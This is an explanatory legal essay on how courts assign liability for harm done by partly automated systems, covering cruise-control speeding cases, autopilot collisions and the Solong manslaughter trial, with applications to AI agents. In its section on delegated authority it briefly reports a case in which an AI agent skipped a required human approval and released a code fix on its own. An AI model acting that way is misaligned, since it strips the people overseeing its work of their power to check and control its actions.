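# How the law keeps operators liable for harm done by partly automated systems, and what that means for AI agents

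## Who the operator is and how the law assigns blame

Cars, ships, aircraft, trading desks and missile batteries have relied on automation for decades. When one of these systems does harm, a court or tribunal has to decide which person or organisation is legally responsible. The rules come from tort law (the law of civil wrongs, such as carelessness that injures someone), criminal law and military law, and most of them are older than the machines. All these cases raise the question of whether someone who delegates a task to a machine is still to blame for the harm it does.

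California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The bar is narrow, because they may still make the arguments a good defence lawyer would prefer: that the AI didn't cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault.

### Operators, enterprises and manufacturers

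"Operator" can mean either a person or an organisation. The front-line operator is the person at the controls or on watch when the automation acts, such as a driver, a ship's master, a pilot, a trader or a member of a missile crew. The operating enterprise is the organisation that uses the system and profits from it or commands it, such as an airline, a broker or an armed force. The manufacturer designs, builds or programs the system, and is usually not present when it fails.

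Suppose a bakery runs a delivery van that steers and brakes for itself on main roads while a driver supervises. The bakery has never trained its drivers on the system, and the van's software has a fault that the manufacturer knew about but did not fix. One evening at dusk, while the driver is reading a message on a phone, the fault causes the van to miss a cyclist in its path, and it hits her. The driver, the bakery and the manufacturer can all be liable for the accident, and a finding against one does not clear the others. The driver can be liable for not watching, the manufacturer for the software, and the bakery both for the missing training and, as employer, for the driver's carelessness.

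AI products add more candidates to the list. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and a working group of more than 20 legal specialists, distinguishes model developers, tool providers, platform providers and the firms that assemble the finished system. These four share the manufacturer's role. A "deployer" that uses the system for its business is an operating enterprise, and the end user who gives the instructions is the closest equivalent to a front-line operator. One company can fill several of these roles at once.

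### Partial automation and the SAE levels

Under partial automation, a machine performs part of a task while a person keeps the duty to supervise it or take over. The usual vocabulary for road vehicles comes from the engineering standards body SAE International, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving features into six levels.

| Level | SAE's name | What the person in the driving seat does |
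|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Drives, with warnings or momentary help at most |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Drives and supervises; the car helps with steering or with speed |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Drives and supervises; the car helps with both |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Need not drive while the feature is on, but must take over on request |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | Rides, within limited areas or conditions |
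| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Rides, under all conditions |

SAE keeps the word "partial" for Level 2, though in the broader sense used for ships and aircraft it fits Levels 1 to 3.

At Level 2 the person is still the driver, even when the car is steering, accelerating and braking. According to SAE's public chart, reproduced in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), the driver "must constantly supervise" and step in whenever safety requires it, whether or not the car gives a warning. At Level 3 the system does all of the driving in the conditions it was built for. The person may stop supervising but, according to *Levels of Automation* from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, "must be available to take over upon request". Arguments about blame at Level 3 are therefore likely to centre on whether the car requested a handover, how much time it left, and what the person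 did with that time.

The levels are technical descriptions, not rules of law, but the way SAE International defines roles matters a good deal in court. Each role depends on the design of the system, not on how people behave. A driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control engaged still has the role of driver "even while s/he is neglecting it". Likewise, a Level 2 car remains Level 2 even if its driver treats it as Level 3. The level also depends on which feature is engaged, so a car can change levels during a single trip, and the record of what was switched on becomes evidence.

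### AI agents and delegated authority

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal someone has set. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which proposes law reform in England and Wales, gives the example of a person who tells an agent to plan and book a holiday. The agent splits the goal into steps (a destination, flights, a hotel, a budget), then carries them out, buying the tickets through a web browser. If a chatbot only suggested flights, the user would have to buy the tickets and would have a last chance to catch a mistake before doing so.

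Delegated authority is the permission a person or company gives an agent to act on their behalf, within stated or implied limits. An agent booking a trip might have a stated limit of £2,000 and an implied limit against booking it for the week of the user's wedding, which few users would think to write down. Stated limits can fail too. IMDA recounts a case in which an agent had fixed a bug in a company's code and needed the head of engineering to approve the release. He was off work in another time zone, and the agent bypassed the approval step and released the fix.

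The law of agency determines when a person who permits someone else to act for them is bound by that person's dealings, but it fits AI agents awkwardly because they are not legal persons. In practice, the driver of a Level 2 car also sits at the controls and can take the wheel, while an AI agent may have no front-line operator between the instruction and the result.

### Compensation, punishment, penalties and discipline

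The bakery van crash could lead to several separate proceedings. In a civil claim, the cyclist seeks compensation and must show that her case is more likely right than wrong. In a prosecution, the state seeks punishment and must prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt. Because that standard is higher, a driver can be acquitted and still owe damages for the same crash. In regulatory proceedings, the authority that supervises an industry can fine the bakery or suspend a licence for breach of a rule, often without showing that the breach hurt anyone.

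If the van belonged to an army, the driver might also face military discipline. A superior officer or a court-martial can reprimand, demote or dismiss a service member for neglect of duty, but the injured person receives nothing. Criminal courts handle command responsibility, which is a commander's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes. It carries a much heavier stigma than military discipline.

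### Negligence

Negligence is a breach of a duty to take reasonable care that causes foreseeable harm. A claimant has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that the defendant fell below the standard of a reasonable person in the same position, that this breach caused her loss, and that the loss is real and of a kind the law compensates. All four are easy to prove against the van driver. Road users owe each other a duty of care, and the driver breached it by reading a phone. A watchful driver would have braked, so the breach caused the injuries that put the claimant in hospital.

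A company whose AI agent did something bizarre would defend itself mainly by arguing that the harm was unforeseeable. According to IMDA's working group, liability depends on whether the defendant could have foreseen the risk of harm and the type of harm, but generally not the precise way the harm came about. In the group's example, a company deploys a trading agent, which then steals from other users' accounts. The company might never have imagined theft, but it could certainly have imagined a trading agent losing people money, and financial loss is the type of harm that occurred. Some members argued that everybody now knows agents behave unpredictably, so whoever grants one a wide range of action has foreseen and accepted the risk. That seems too broad as a general rule, because it would make almost any outcome foreseeable and the test meaningless. The group also accepted that a sufficiently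 general agent might one day cause a type of harm that nobody could have anticipated, in which case the victim may bear the loss alone.

Causation can also be hard to prove. The ordinary test is whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's breach, and when several companies are behind an opaque system, the claimant may be unable to say whose breach caused the harm. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a panel of legal experts under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a non-binding statement on how English law treats AI harms. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports the panel's view that problems of proof with AI are no worse than those courts already handle elsewhere. The panel also pointed to a doctrine for cases in which several parties each contributed to one harm and no single contribution was decisive. In the panel's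 example, retold in Bishop and Richards-Gaskin's *New tech, old law* (2026), two waste plants, one run by human staff and one by an AI system, negligently discharge equal amounts into a river, and only the combined discharge pushes the pollution past a threshold. To prove causation, it can be enough that each plant materially contributed to the damage.

Herbosch (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *Liability for AI Agents* by drawing on medical malpractice, where judges have long had to decide whether a patient would have recovered with proper treatment. Part of the Singapore group disagreed, and thought AI cases were unlike any others because the technology is obscure and developers know much more about it than victims do. The disagreement is mostly about the cost of bringing a claim, because a doctrine that allows one in principle is not much help to a consumer who would need the developer's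 proprietary code and an expert to read it.

A system's autonomy may shift liability between defendants more than it removes it. *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), published by SCL, a society of technology lawyers, reports that careless users are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, while developers of general-purpose models are less exposed to liability when a customer uses the model for an untested purpose. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, which covers the same UKJT statement, reports that the more a system does without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does autonomously.

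### Liability without the defendant's own carelessness

Strict liability does not depend on proof of fault or intent. In the classic English case, *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a landowner had to pay when water from his reservoir burst into a neighbour's mine. The claimant has to prove that the rule covers the thing in question, that it escaped, and that the escape caused the damage. Defendants cannot avoid liability under such a rule by arguing that the machine acted by itself, because it doesn't matter how careful they were. The main dispute is over whether the rule applies. Some of IMDA's members liked the analogy between water escaping from a reservoir and a misbehaving agent, but others resisted classing AI agents as "dangerous things".

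Product liability is the form of strict liability most likely to apply to a manufacturer. The claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not how the defect arose. Unpredictable behaviour may help her as evidence of the defect. The obstacle in English law is that software may not count as a "product". SCL reports the UKJT's view that English strict liability typically covers AI only inside a tangible object, so it covers the software in the bakery's van but probably not the same model sold as an online service. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, also covers standalone software. As the law firm Freshfields notes, the directive in certain cases lets a court presume the defect or the causal link unless the defendant disproves it.

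Vicarious liability makes one legal person, typically an employer, pay for a wrong that another committed. The claimant must prove the employee's wrong, the employment (or something close to it), and a sufficient connection between the wrong and the job. This is the one doctrine that a machine's autonomy can defeat outright. Mishcon de Reya explains that an AI has no legal personality and cannot commit a wrong, so there is nothing for the employer to be vicariously liable for. The bakery is liable for its driver's inattention, but if it replaces the driver with a self-driving van, the cyclist has to prove fault in the bakery's own conduct or rely on another doctrine.

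A non-delegable duty can fill some of the gap. Its holder stays liable for a breach even after properly handing the task to someone else. Hospitals owe such a duty to patients, and employers to staff. The claimant must prove that the duty existed, that the defendant passed on a task central to it, and that a failure in that task injured her. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin describe a hospital trust that buys a diagnostic tool from an outside developer. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust is still liable, though it can ask the developer to contribute to the damages. They add that these duties are rare. It is also unsettled whether such a duty covers a tool's error when no human was negligent. The leading case, *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), concerned negligence by an outside contractor, so a court would have to extend its reasoning.

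Comparative fault divides the damages by percentage of blame, and the defendant usually has to prove that the claimant or someone else deserves a share. Suppose the cyclist's losses are $200,000, and a jury puts 40 per cent of the fault on the driver, 30 on the manufacturer, 20 on the bakery for its lack of training and 10 on the cyclist, who had no lights. She recovers $180,000. The bakery owes $40,000 for its own share and may also have to pay the driver's $80,000, because it is vicariously liable for the driver. In some legal systems she may collect the full $180,000 from any one defendant, who must then pursue the others for their shares. The jury assigns no percentage to the van's software, because only people and organisations can be at fault, so blame for any software error is included in their shares.

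### Crimes

Most serious crimes require intent, knowledge, or recklessness (consciously taking an unjustified risk), which can be hard to prove when an AI system acted autonomously. PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* relates the Law Commission's example of a company that lets an AI system write to investors. The messages contain false statements, but no employee knew this because none had checked them. If the company had told the system to lie, that instruction would establish intent. Without one, the prosecution may have to argue that sending unchecked messages was itself reckless. If that argument fails, there is what the Law Commission calls a "liability gap", in which "no natural or legal person is liable" (quoted in the news site Legal Cheek).

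Gross negligence is carelessness bad enough to be punished as a crime, even if the defendant didn't know of the danger. For manslaughter of this kind, English prosecutors must prove a duty of care, a breach that caused the death, an obvious and serious risk of death, and a lapse so bad that the jury considers it criminal. In the leading case, *R v Adomako* (1994), an anaesthetist monitoring a patient on a ventilator failed for several minutes to notice that a tube had come loose from the machine. In such a trial, a system's long record of working properly makes inattention easier to understand, but a person whose only remaining job was to watch it has few other excuses.

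Criminal law also requires a voluntary act, or a failure to do something the law demanded. A person who has an unexpected seizure at the wheel has not acted voluntarily. A driver whose car controlled its own speed might argue something similar, and the prosecutor would likely reply that the driver switched the system on and left it on. Whether the act was voluntary becomes decisive for strict-liability offences, where the prosecutor does not have to prove a mental element such as intent. Speeding is commonly one of these offences, so the driver can contest little except whether the speeding was the driver's act.

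## Drivers caught speeding on cruise control

Two American drivers, eight years apart, appealed their speeding convictions, arguing that a faulty cruise control had caused their speeding, and both lost. The penalties were small and neither court was the highest in its state, but both courts directly addressed what happens to a legal duty when the person who owes it leaves the task to a machine.

### State v. Packin

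In *State v. Packin* (1969), the Superior Court of New Jersey upheld Milton Packin's conviction for driving at 69 mph in a 50 mph zone. His cruise control was meant to hold a speed chosen on a dial until the driver turned it off or braked. Packin testified that he had set it to 50 mph after a repairer fixed it early that morning. He did not look at the speedometer after that. He said that the car "took off", and that he had noticed and was already stopping when a state trooper flagged him down.

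Packin's first defence was that he had not been "driving", because the cruise control was operating the car. The court answered that a motorist who entrusts a car to an automatic device is still driving it, and is "no less responsible for its operation" if the device fails to do something the law requires of the motorist. Drivers cannot avoid a traffic duty by delegating the task to a machine. If Packin had not been driving, nobody in a car going 69 on a public road would have owed a driver's duties, which would be odd.

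Packin also argued that setting the cruise control to 50 showed he had meant to obey the limit. The court held that the offence did not require intent to speed, so the setting was no defence.

Packin might have lost even if the prosecution had needed to prove carelessness, because a careful driver would probably have glanced at the speedometer after a repair that same morning.

### State v. Baker

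In *State v. Baker* (1977), the Court of Appeals of Kansas reviewed Keith Baker's conviction for driving 77 mph in a 55 mph zone. Baker had offered to prove that his cruise control stuck in the "accelerate" position, and that he hit the off button and the coast button and tapped the brakes, but nothing worked immediately. He later had the device repaired. The trial judge excluded all of this at the prosecution's request, which left Baker with no defence to present, and fined him $10 plus costs.

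On appeal, Baker conceded that the state did not have to prove intent, a point Packin had disputed. Kansas treated speeding as an "absolute liability" offence, its term for strict liability. Baker argued that even this kind of offence requires a voluntary act, and that his speeding was not voluntary. He also argued that he was not legally the "driver", because the statute defined a driver as someone in "actual physical control" of the vehicle.

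The court accepted that a driver would have a valid defence if the speeding resulted from an unforeseen event that he had not caused and could not prevent. But Baker's evidence concerned a device over which he "had or should have had absolute control". He had chosen to drive and had switched on the cruise control himself, so he was "the agent in causing the act of speeding". The court then repeated New Jersey's rule about delegation in nearly the same words, and dismissed the argument that he was not the driver as "entirely without merit". He was guilty even if all his evidence was true, though that evidence might have supported a lighter sentence.

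### When the brakes or the throttle fail

Baker had relied on earlier cases in which drivers escaped conviction because part of the car broke. In *State v. Kremer* (1962), the Supreme Court of Minnesota reversed the conviction of a man who had driven through a flashing red light in Minneapolis because his brakes failed. He had never had trouble with them before and knew of no defect. The ordinance did not require intent to break the law, but the court held that a driver must at least intend the act that breaks it, and Kremer had not intended to keep going.

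*State v. Weller* (1967), from the Connecticut Court of Appeals, is a closer match because it involved speeding. Weller had slowed behind another car and then accelerated. When he let up on the pedal, his Rambler kept gaining speed because the spring that closes the throttle had broken. He entered a radar zone at 72 mph and left it at 80, where the limit was 45. He then shifted into neutral and pulled over before any officer signalled to him. The court allowed an inference that the operator of a speeding car is responsible for its speed, but it set aside Weller's conviction because he had rebutted that inference. Later in 1967, the Connecticut Appellate Court upheld another driver's speeding conviction in *State v. Zullo* and said Weller's car had gone out of control through no fault of his.

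The Kansas court did not reject these decisions. It said that brakes and throttles are "essential components", whereas a cruise control is a device "to which the driver has voluntarily delegated partial control". Every driver has to rely on brakes, but Baker could have controlled his speed with the pedal instead of using cruise control.

The Ohio Supreme Court was harsher. In *City of Kettering v. Greene* (1966), it reinstated the conviction of a bus driver who had gone past a stop sign when his brakes failed, and held that brake failure is no legal excuse. It cited, among other decisions, *Stump v. Phillians* (1965), in which it had reasoned that a vehicle's operator controls the brakes and their maintenance and must keep them in working order at all times, so ordinary care is not enough. In *Bird v. Hart* (1965), the court had called brake failure a "self-created emergency".

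That reasoning fits people who maintain their own cars much better than it fits Greene. He drove whichever bus his employer assigned to him, and a lower court had excused him partly because maintaining the brakes was not his job. His employer had the control that the Ohio judges attributed to drivers, yet Greene was the one convicted. Ohio's position was also not the general one. Danker (1967), in *Brake Failure as Negligence Per Se*, noted that courts hearing civil claims disagreed on how to treat drivers who had not known of a defect before their brakes failed.

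More recently, the District Court of Queensland, in Australia, sided with Minnesota in *Bennett v Sullivan* (2008). A speed camera had caught the driver at 72 km/h in a 60 zone as he went down a steep hill. He had noticed trouble with his brakes twice that day but believed he had corrected it, and when he stopped after the camera flashed, he found cut wires. The magistrate believed him and dismissed the charge. The judge upheld the dismissal because the speeding had arguably happened independently of the driver's will, but added that other drivers with the same story might not be believed.

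### Problems with the line drawn in Baker

The New Jersey court distinguished Kremer's case more simply. A driver whose brakes suddenly fail has no opportunity to correct the problem, while Packin "had but to touch the brake" to disengage the cruise control and slow down. This is a good distinction when touching the brake works. But according to Baker's evidence, he had tapped the brakes and the car had not responded at once. If so, he was in much the same position as Kremer or Weller until it did. The Kansas court quoted the New Jersey passage anyway, without explaining how it applied to a driver who had already tried the brakes.

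It did point out that Baker managed to stop when the police told him to, but Weller also managed to stop, and a court acquitted him. The important questions are how long Baker was unable to slow down and whether he could have done something else sooner, such as braking harder or shifting into neutral. "Not immediately" might mean two seconds or two minutes, and nobody found out because the trial judge excluded the evidence.

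The legal philosopher Larry Alexander argued that the outcome of the case depended on an arbitrary choice about when the offence began. The offence included a voluntary act if it began when Baker switched on the cruise control, but not if it began when the car passed 55 mph. Anyone could be convicted if the starting point were early enough, since every adult's conduct can be traced to some earlier voluntary act, such as Weller pressing his accelerator.

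Husak and McLaughlin, in *Time-Frames, Voluntary Acts, and Strict Liability* (1993), replied that the Kansas court had not chosen a starting point. A driver cannot begin to speed before the car exceeds the limit, so switching on cruise control cannot be the start of speeding. They read the court as relying on the claims that cruise control is inessential and that drivers delegate to it, and they thought both claims irrelevant to guilt. They asked why a driver should be held responsible for the unforeseeable failure of an optional device but not of a necessary one. They suspected that the court had decided the case wrongly.

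One argument for the court's position is that a driver who uses an optional convenience exposes other people to an extra risk, so it seems fair that the driver rather than a stranger should bear the loss if it goes wrong. But that justifies compensation better than it justifies a criminal conviction. A more practical argument is that a trooper at the roadside can't tell a malfunction from a high setting, and high settings are common. *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* (2021), a report from the IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, says that drivers are substantially more likely to speed when they use cruise control that also keeps a distance from the car ahead, and that many choose a speed above the limit. Courts therefore have reason to be sceptical when a driver blames a malfunction, but they can still hear the evidence and disbelieve it, as the Queensland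 judge expected would sometimes happen.

In a later article, *Rethinking the Act Requirement*, Husak suggested that criminal liability should require control instead of a voluntary act. A control test gives more sensible results in the car cases than asking which parts are essential. Packin would lose, because he could have braked as soon as he looked at the speedometer. Weller would win, at least for the time he reasonably needed to think of shifting into neutral. Baker's case would depend on the evidence that the trial judge refused to hear.

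### Automation that the driver did not choose

Most cars and trucks now come with cruise control, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Cruise Control May Prevent Speeding, But Slow Reaction Times*. By itself this makes little difference to the rule, because a driver still decides whether to switch it on. Quartz's *When your self-driving car crashes, you could still be the one who gets sued* describes Packin's case as fairly straightforward because he could turn the device on and set its speed.

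The Kansas distinction is harder to apply when the driver makes no such decision. In many modern cars, the accelerator pedal sends a signal to a computer, which opens the throttle. Suppose the software opens it too far and the car speeds. The software is automation, but it is also an essential component, because the driver can't drive the car without it. She should probably be treated like Weller, since the only difference is that software does part of the work of a cable and a spring. Her choice to drive a car with that software doesn't distinguish her from Weller, who also chose to drive a car with that spring. The same reasoning would apply to a speed-control feature that comes on with the engine and can't be turned off.

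If the person also cannot override the system, they begin to resemble a passenger. The Kansas opinion mentions *People v. Shaughnessy* (1971), in which a New York court acquitted a passenger in a trespassing car because she had done nothing voluntary to cause the trespass. *Criminal Liability Issues Created by Autonomous Vehicles* (Douma and Palodichuk, 2012) similarly treats speeding by a car that needs no meaningful input from anyone inside as a vehicle malfunction. If the car has an override button, legislators have to decide whether the person must watch the car continuously or only respond to its alerts, and manufacturers need to record whether the person or the system was in control at the relevant moment.

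In *The Google Made Me Do It*, Westbrook (2017) proposes keeping the human operator liable for minor traffic violations and strict-liability offences, even in a self-driving car. For strict-liability offences, the operator could recover the cost from the manufacturer through product liability. Police would know whom to ticket, but the manufacturer could only reimburse money, and the operator would still have the conviction.

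### Small fines and prison sentences

The usual justification for strict liability in traffic law comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morissette v. United States* (1952). Justice Robert Jackson wrote that legislatures had created many regulatory offences without a mental element because modern traffic, industry and trade could injure people whatever anyone intended. He added that people can usually avoid breaking such rules by taking reasonable care, that the penalties are usually small, and that a conviction does not gravely damage a person's reputation. The courts in Kremer's and Baker's cases both quoted his point about reasonable care. The Minnesota judges thought it did not apply to a driver who had not been negligent. The Kansas judges thought Baker had not shown that avoiding the offence would have required more than ordinary care.

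A $10 fine fits Jackson's description. Proving what each speeding driver was thinking would cost far more than the fine, and even a driver fined unfairly loses little. Some states have taken such cases out of criminal law. Kremer failed to stop at a flashing red signal, which Westbrook explains is a civil infraction in Michigan, with a fine of up to $100.

Morissette, by contrast, was convicted of stealing government property. He had collected spent practice-bomb casings from an Air Force range, thinking the government had abandoned them, and sold them for $84. The trial court sentenced him to two months in prison or a $200 fine. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because theft is an old and shameful crime and Congress had not clearly removed the requirement of intent. In a footnote, Jackson quoted scholar Francis Sayre's warning that substantial punishment of morally innocent people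 would outrage the community enough to make the law unenforceable.

In Canada, the severity of the penalty matters in constitutional law. Canadian courts use "absolute liability" for offences to which reasonable care is no defence. In the Nova Scotia County Court's *R. v. Ostarcevic* (1984), a taxi driver doing 141 km/h in a 100 zone blamed a faulty speedometer and lost. His penalty was $50 plus costs and a week's suspension from driving. The judge said that a lack of volition would still have been a defence, but Ostarcevic had controlled his speed and was only mistaken about what it was. Packin made a similar mistake when he assumed he was still doing 50. Baker, by contrast, claimed that he knew he was speeding and could not stop.

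The position is different when an offence can lead to prison. The Supreme Court of Canada held in 1985 that "absolute liability and imprisonment cannot be combined", as quoted in the trade magazine Canadian Underwriter. Jane Raham later tested that rule after Ontario charged her with "stunt driving", which could lead to jail, for passing a tractor-trailer at 131 km/h in an 80 zone. According to Law360 Canada's *Catch the drift*, she had sped up out of fear when the truck seemed to accelerate alongside her. In 2010 the province's Court of Appeal ordered a new trial so that she could argue that she had taken reasonable steps to avoid the offence. Hastie's commentary on the decision, *R. v. Raham*, notes that the regulations defined this stunt in the same terms as ordinary speeding by 50 km/h or more, and that the penalty apparently decided the matter.

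Quebec goes further and lets drivers plead reasonable care against an ordinary speeding charge. According to the Quebec Court of Appeal, the driver has to prove the defence on the balance of probabilities. Packin could have relied there on the repair that morning, though he would have had to explain why he never checked the speedometer. Baker could have put his evidence before the judge. For an offence that carries years in prison, the prosecutor would have to prove fault in how the defendant used or supervised the system, not just that the defendant had switched it on. JURIST's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023) reports homicide charges, which are offences of this kind, against two users of driving automation.

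## Autopilots and the duty to keep a lookout in the air and at sea

Packin and Baker each blamed a faulty cruise control. But an autopilot can cause a collision even when it works perfectly, because if it only holds a course, it won't steer around anything in the way. After two such collisions, one over Ohio in 1947 and one in the North Sea in 2025, the courts asked what the person in charge should have been doing while the autopilot steered.

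### Brouse v. United States

On the morning of 18 July 1947, a US Army "Black Widow" fighter hit an Aeronca Cub, a light aircraft, over Wauseon, Ohio. The fighter was flying at 220 mph under "robot control", or autopilot. The Cub fell to the ground, killing its owner and pilot, Walter Hyde Jr., 23, and his passenger, Joanne Kyle, an 18-year-old high school student. The army pilot didn't know he had hit another plane until he returned to base.

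In *Brouse v. United States* (1949), the fighter pilot testified that he had kept a constant lookout and checked in every direction every 15 seconds. Judge Freed of the federal district court found that the pilot had not kept a proper lookout, and that a proper one would have prevented the collision. Freed wrote that a pilot who leaves the flying to an autopilot must still watch for other aircraft the whole time. He called this duty "unavoidable" and thought it particularly clear on an established airway like the one the fighter was crossing. The judge also found breaches of the civil aviation rules.

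Freed did not say whether he disbelieved the pilot about the 15-second checks or thought them too infrequent. Even if the pilot did look every 15 seconds, the fighter, at 220 mph, covered more than nine-tenths of a mile between checks. "Unavoidable" did not mean strict liability, because the families still had to prove that the pilot kept a poor lookout and that this caused the crash. A pilot who had watched carefully and could not have seen the Cub would probably have won.

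Freed awarded $6,500 for the financial loss that Hyde's death caused his father, $2,800 for the destroyed plane and $10,582.50 for Kyle's death. The families had sued the government under the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which makes the United States liable for its employees' negligence at work much as a private employer would be. The government was therefore vicariously liable for the pilot's poor lookout, not for anything the autopilot did.

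### The Solong collision

On 10 March 2025 the container ship Solong was sailing from Grangemouth in Scotland to Rotterdam. Its master, Vladimir Motin, took over the watch at 07:00 and was alone on it, according to the *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2025) by the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB). The tanker Stena Immaculate was at anchor off the Humber estuary with more than 220,000 barrels of jet fuel aboard.

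Mr Justice Andrew Baker (2026) found in a civil case, *MS "Solong" Schiffahrtsgesellschaft mbH & Co KG & Anor v Samskip Multimodal*, that the tanker would have appeared on Solong's radar at about 09:10, some 9.5 nautical miles away and directly ahead. Solong kept its course at a steady 16 knots for the next 37 minutes and struck the tanker's side at 09:46:57. The fuel caught fire. Able Seaman Mark Pernia, who was 38, had been greasing equipment at Solong's bow, under a cover that blocked most of his view ahead. He died, and nobody has found his body. Everyone else on the two ships survived.

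Prosecutors charged Motin with gross negligence manslaughter. He told the jury that he identified the risk of collision with the tanker at 8 miles, watched it by eye from about 3 miles, and planned to turn at 1 mile. He said he then tried to switch from autopilot to manual steering but pressed the wrong button, and the ship did not respond. The autopilot button had a sticker of a robot's head, which he said he mistook for a smiley face and took to mean manual steering. He said he next suspected a fault that had affected a sister ship and tried the remedy for it, which did not work. By then the ship was half a mile from the tanker and a little under two minutes from collision. He did not attempt an emergency stop or sound the alarm. Tobin (2026) reported for Reuters that Motin's lawyer argued he was at fault but not grossly negligent.

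The prosecution mainly argued that Motin had not been watching. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *North Sea boat crash captain convicted over ‘exceptionally bad’ negligence* (2026), the ship's data recorder showed no change of course or speed before the impact, and experts found no fault in the equipment. In a closing speech quoted in the BBC's *Ship crash captain 'was at fault', trial told*, prosecutor Julia Faure Walker called it "inconceivable" that an experienced mariner was "unable to press a button". The jury convicted Motin on 2 February 2026.

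The verdict did not settle which version was true, because either could amount to gross negligence, so the trial judge had to decide before passing sentence. In *R v Vladimir Motin*, Mr Justice Andrew Baker (2026) concluded that Motin had more likely failed to keep any proper lookout, probably from about ten minutes before the tanker came within radar range, and had not noticed the tanker until impact or just before. The chief engineer and the cook had been on the bridge with him for 20 to 30 minutes of that time.

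The judge said Motin lied when he claimed the buttons had confused him. Another captain had put the stickers on and explained them to Motin in April 2024, and Motin had since sailed with them for months without trouble. He also didn't mention a steering failure to his crew after abandoning ship.

The judge thought Motin's story made him look worse than the prosecution's did. If it were true, Motin had known he was about to hit a tanker at full speed and had not slowed the ship or warned anyone. A steering failure would have excused him from steering, but he could still have done both of those things. The judge said that the story, if he had believed it, would have called for a longer sentence.

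### Rule 5

Motin breached Rule 5 of the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, which requires every vessel to "at all times maintain a proper look-out by sight and hearing" and by all available means that suit the conditions, in order to fully assess the situation and the risk of collision. On a modern cargo ship, those means include radar. The rule contains no exception for a ship on autopilot.

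SOLAS, the main international convention on safety at sea, regulates steering separately. It permits automatic steering, but the crew must be able to take manual control immediately in heavy traffic, poor visibility and other hazardous situations. A ship could comply with that requirement and still breach Rule 5, because an officer can be ready to take the wheel without keeping a lookout, and he has no reason to take it until he sees something in the way.

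International watchkeeping standards allow the officer of the watch to be the only lookout in daylight if conditions are safe and someone can come to the bridge at once when needed. On Solong, that person was Pernia, the standby lookout, but Motin never called him. If he had, Pernia would not have been at the bow.

Accounts differ on how far anyone could see that morning. The Crown Prosecution Service described the visibility as clear and said the tanker was visible to the naked eye 12 minutes before the collision, when it would have been about 3.2 miles away. MAIB's early findings include reports of patchy visibility in the area, between 0.25 and 2 miles. At 16 knots, somebody relying on their eyes would then have had between one and seven and a half minutes to react. Poor visibility doesn't help Motin much, because radar can detect a tanker in fog, and it would have been a good reason to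 call Pernia to the bridge.

### The test for gross negligence manslaughter

The modern English test comes from *Adomako*, the case of the anaesthetist who missed a loose tube, as later judgments have refined it. Albion Chambers' *When morality and the law divides* sets out the six elements that the Court of Appeal listed in *R v Broughton* (2020). In slightly simplified form, the prosecution must prove that:

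1. the defendant owed the victim a duty of care;
2. the defendant negligently breached it;
3. the breach carried a serious and obvious risk of death;
4. that risk was reasonably foreseeable at the time;
5. the breach caused the death or contributed significantly to it;
6. the breach was bad enough for the jury to consider it gross negligence and therefore a crime.

The first two elements were straightforward. A ship's master owes a duty of care to the crew, and the collision regulations describe what a careful master does. Faure Walker (2026) notes that the prosecution relied on breaches of those regulations and of other international standards. But breaking Rule 5 is not manslaughter in itself. A master who looked away for a minute on an empty sea would breach the rule but would clearly not meet the later elements.

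For the third element, a "serious" risk is much more than minimal or remote, and an "obvious" one is clear and unambiguous. *Regina v Zaman* (2017) confirms that the foreseeable risk must be a risk of death, not just of injury or damage. Motin said he had not known that Pernia was at the bow, and the judge did not reject this, but it made no difference because other members of either crew could easily have been working near the point of impact.

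The fourth element may be hard for prosecutors to prove when the defendant failed to look. In *Rose v Regina* (2017), an optometrist had not properly examined the back of a boy's eyes. A proper examination would have revealed signs of a condition that later killed him, and a jury convicted her of manslaughter. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because the test is what a reasonable person would have foreseen at the time of the breach, not what the defendant would have discovered by doing the job properly.

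A master who never saw the tanker has a weaker argument than the optometrist that he could not foresee a death, because he knew more about the danger beforehand. Without the examination, the optometrist had no particular reason to think that the boy's life was in danger. Motin was approaching, at 16 knots, an anchorage that he knew from earlier voyages, and anyone in that position can foresee a fatal collision if nobody is watching. The judge did not discuss *Rose* in his sentencing remarks, but he did say that the anchorage should have been at the forefront of Motin's mind. The argument would be stronger for a watchkeeper far out at sea with no reason to expect other ships.

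Prosecutors must also prove causation to the criminal standard. In *Broughton*, a man had failed to get medical help for his girlfriend, who died after taking drugs at a festival. St Philips' *R -v- Broughton [2020] EWCA Crim 1093* explains that expert evidence of a 90 per cent chance of survival with treatment was not enough, since she might have died anyway. Motin's case left no such doubt, because a lookout would have had more than half an hour to notice the tanker on radar, and a small turn would have avoided it. The judge said even the general alarm would "surely have saved" Pernia.

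The jury judges the last element, and the length of the failure probably mattered most here. The judge called it a "wholesale failure" of duty "for an extended period of time". He recognised that people make mistakes with familiar equipment, but the experts who addressed this at the trial were master mariners, not behavioural scientists. A future defendant might call behavioural scientists, since there is good evidence that people supervise automation poorly. Their evidence would help to explain a lapse of a few minutes, but would be much less persuasive for one of over half an hour on the approach to an anchorage.

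### The sentence and the disabled watch alarm

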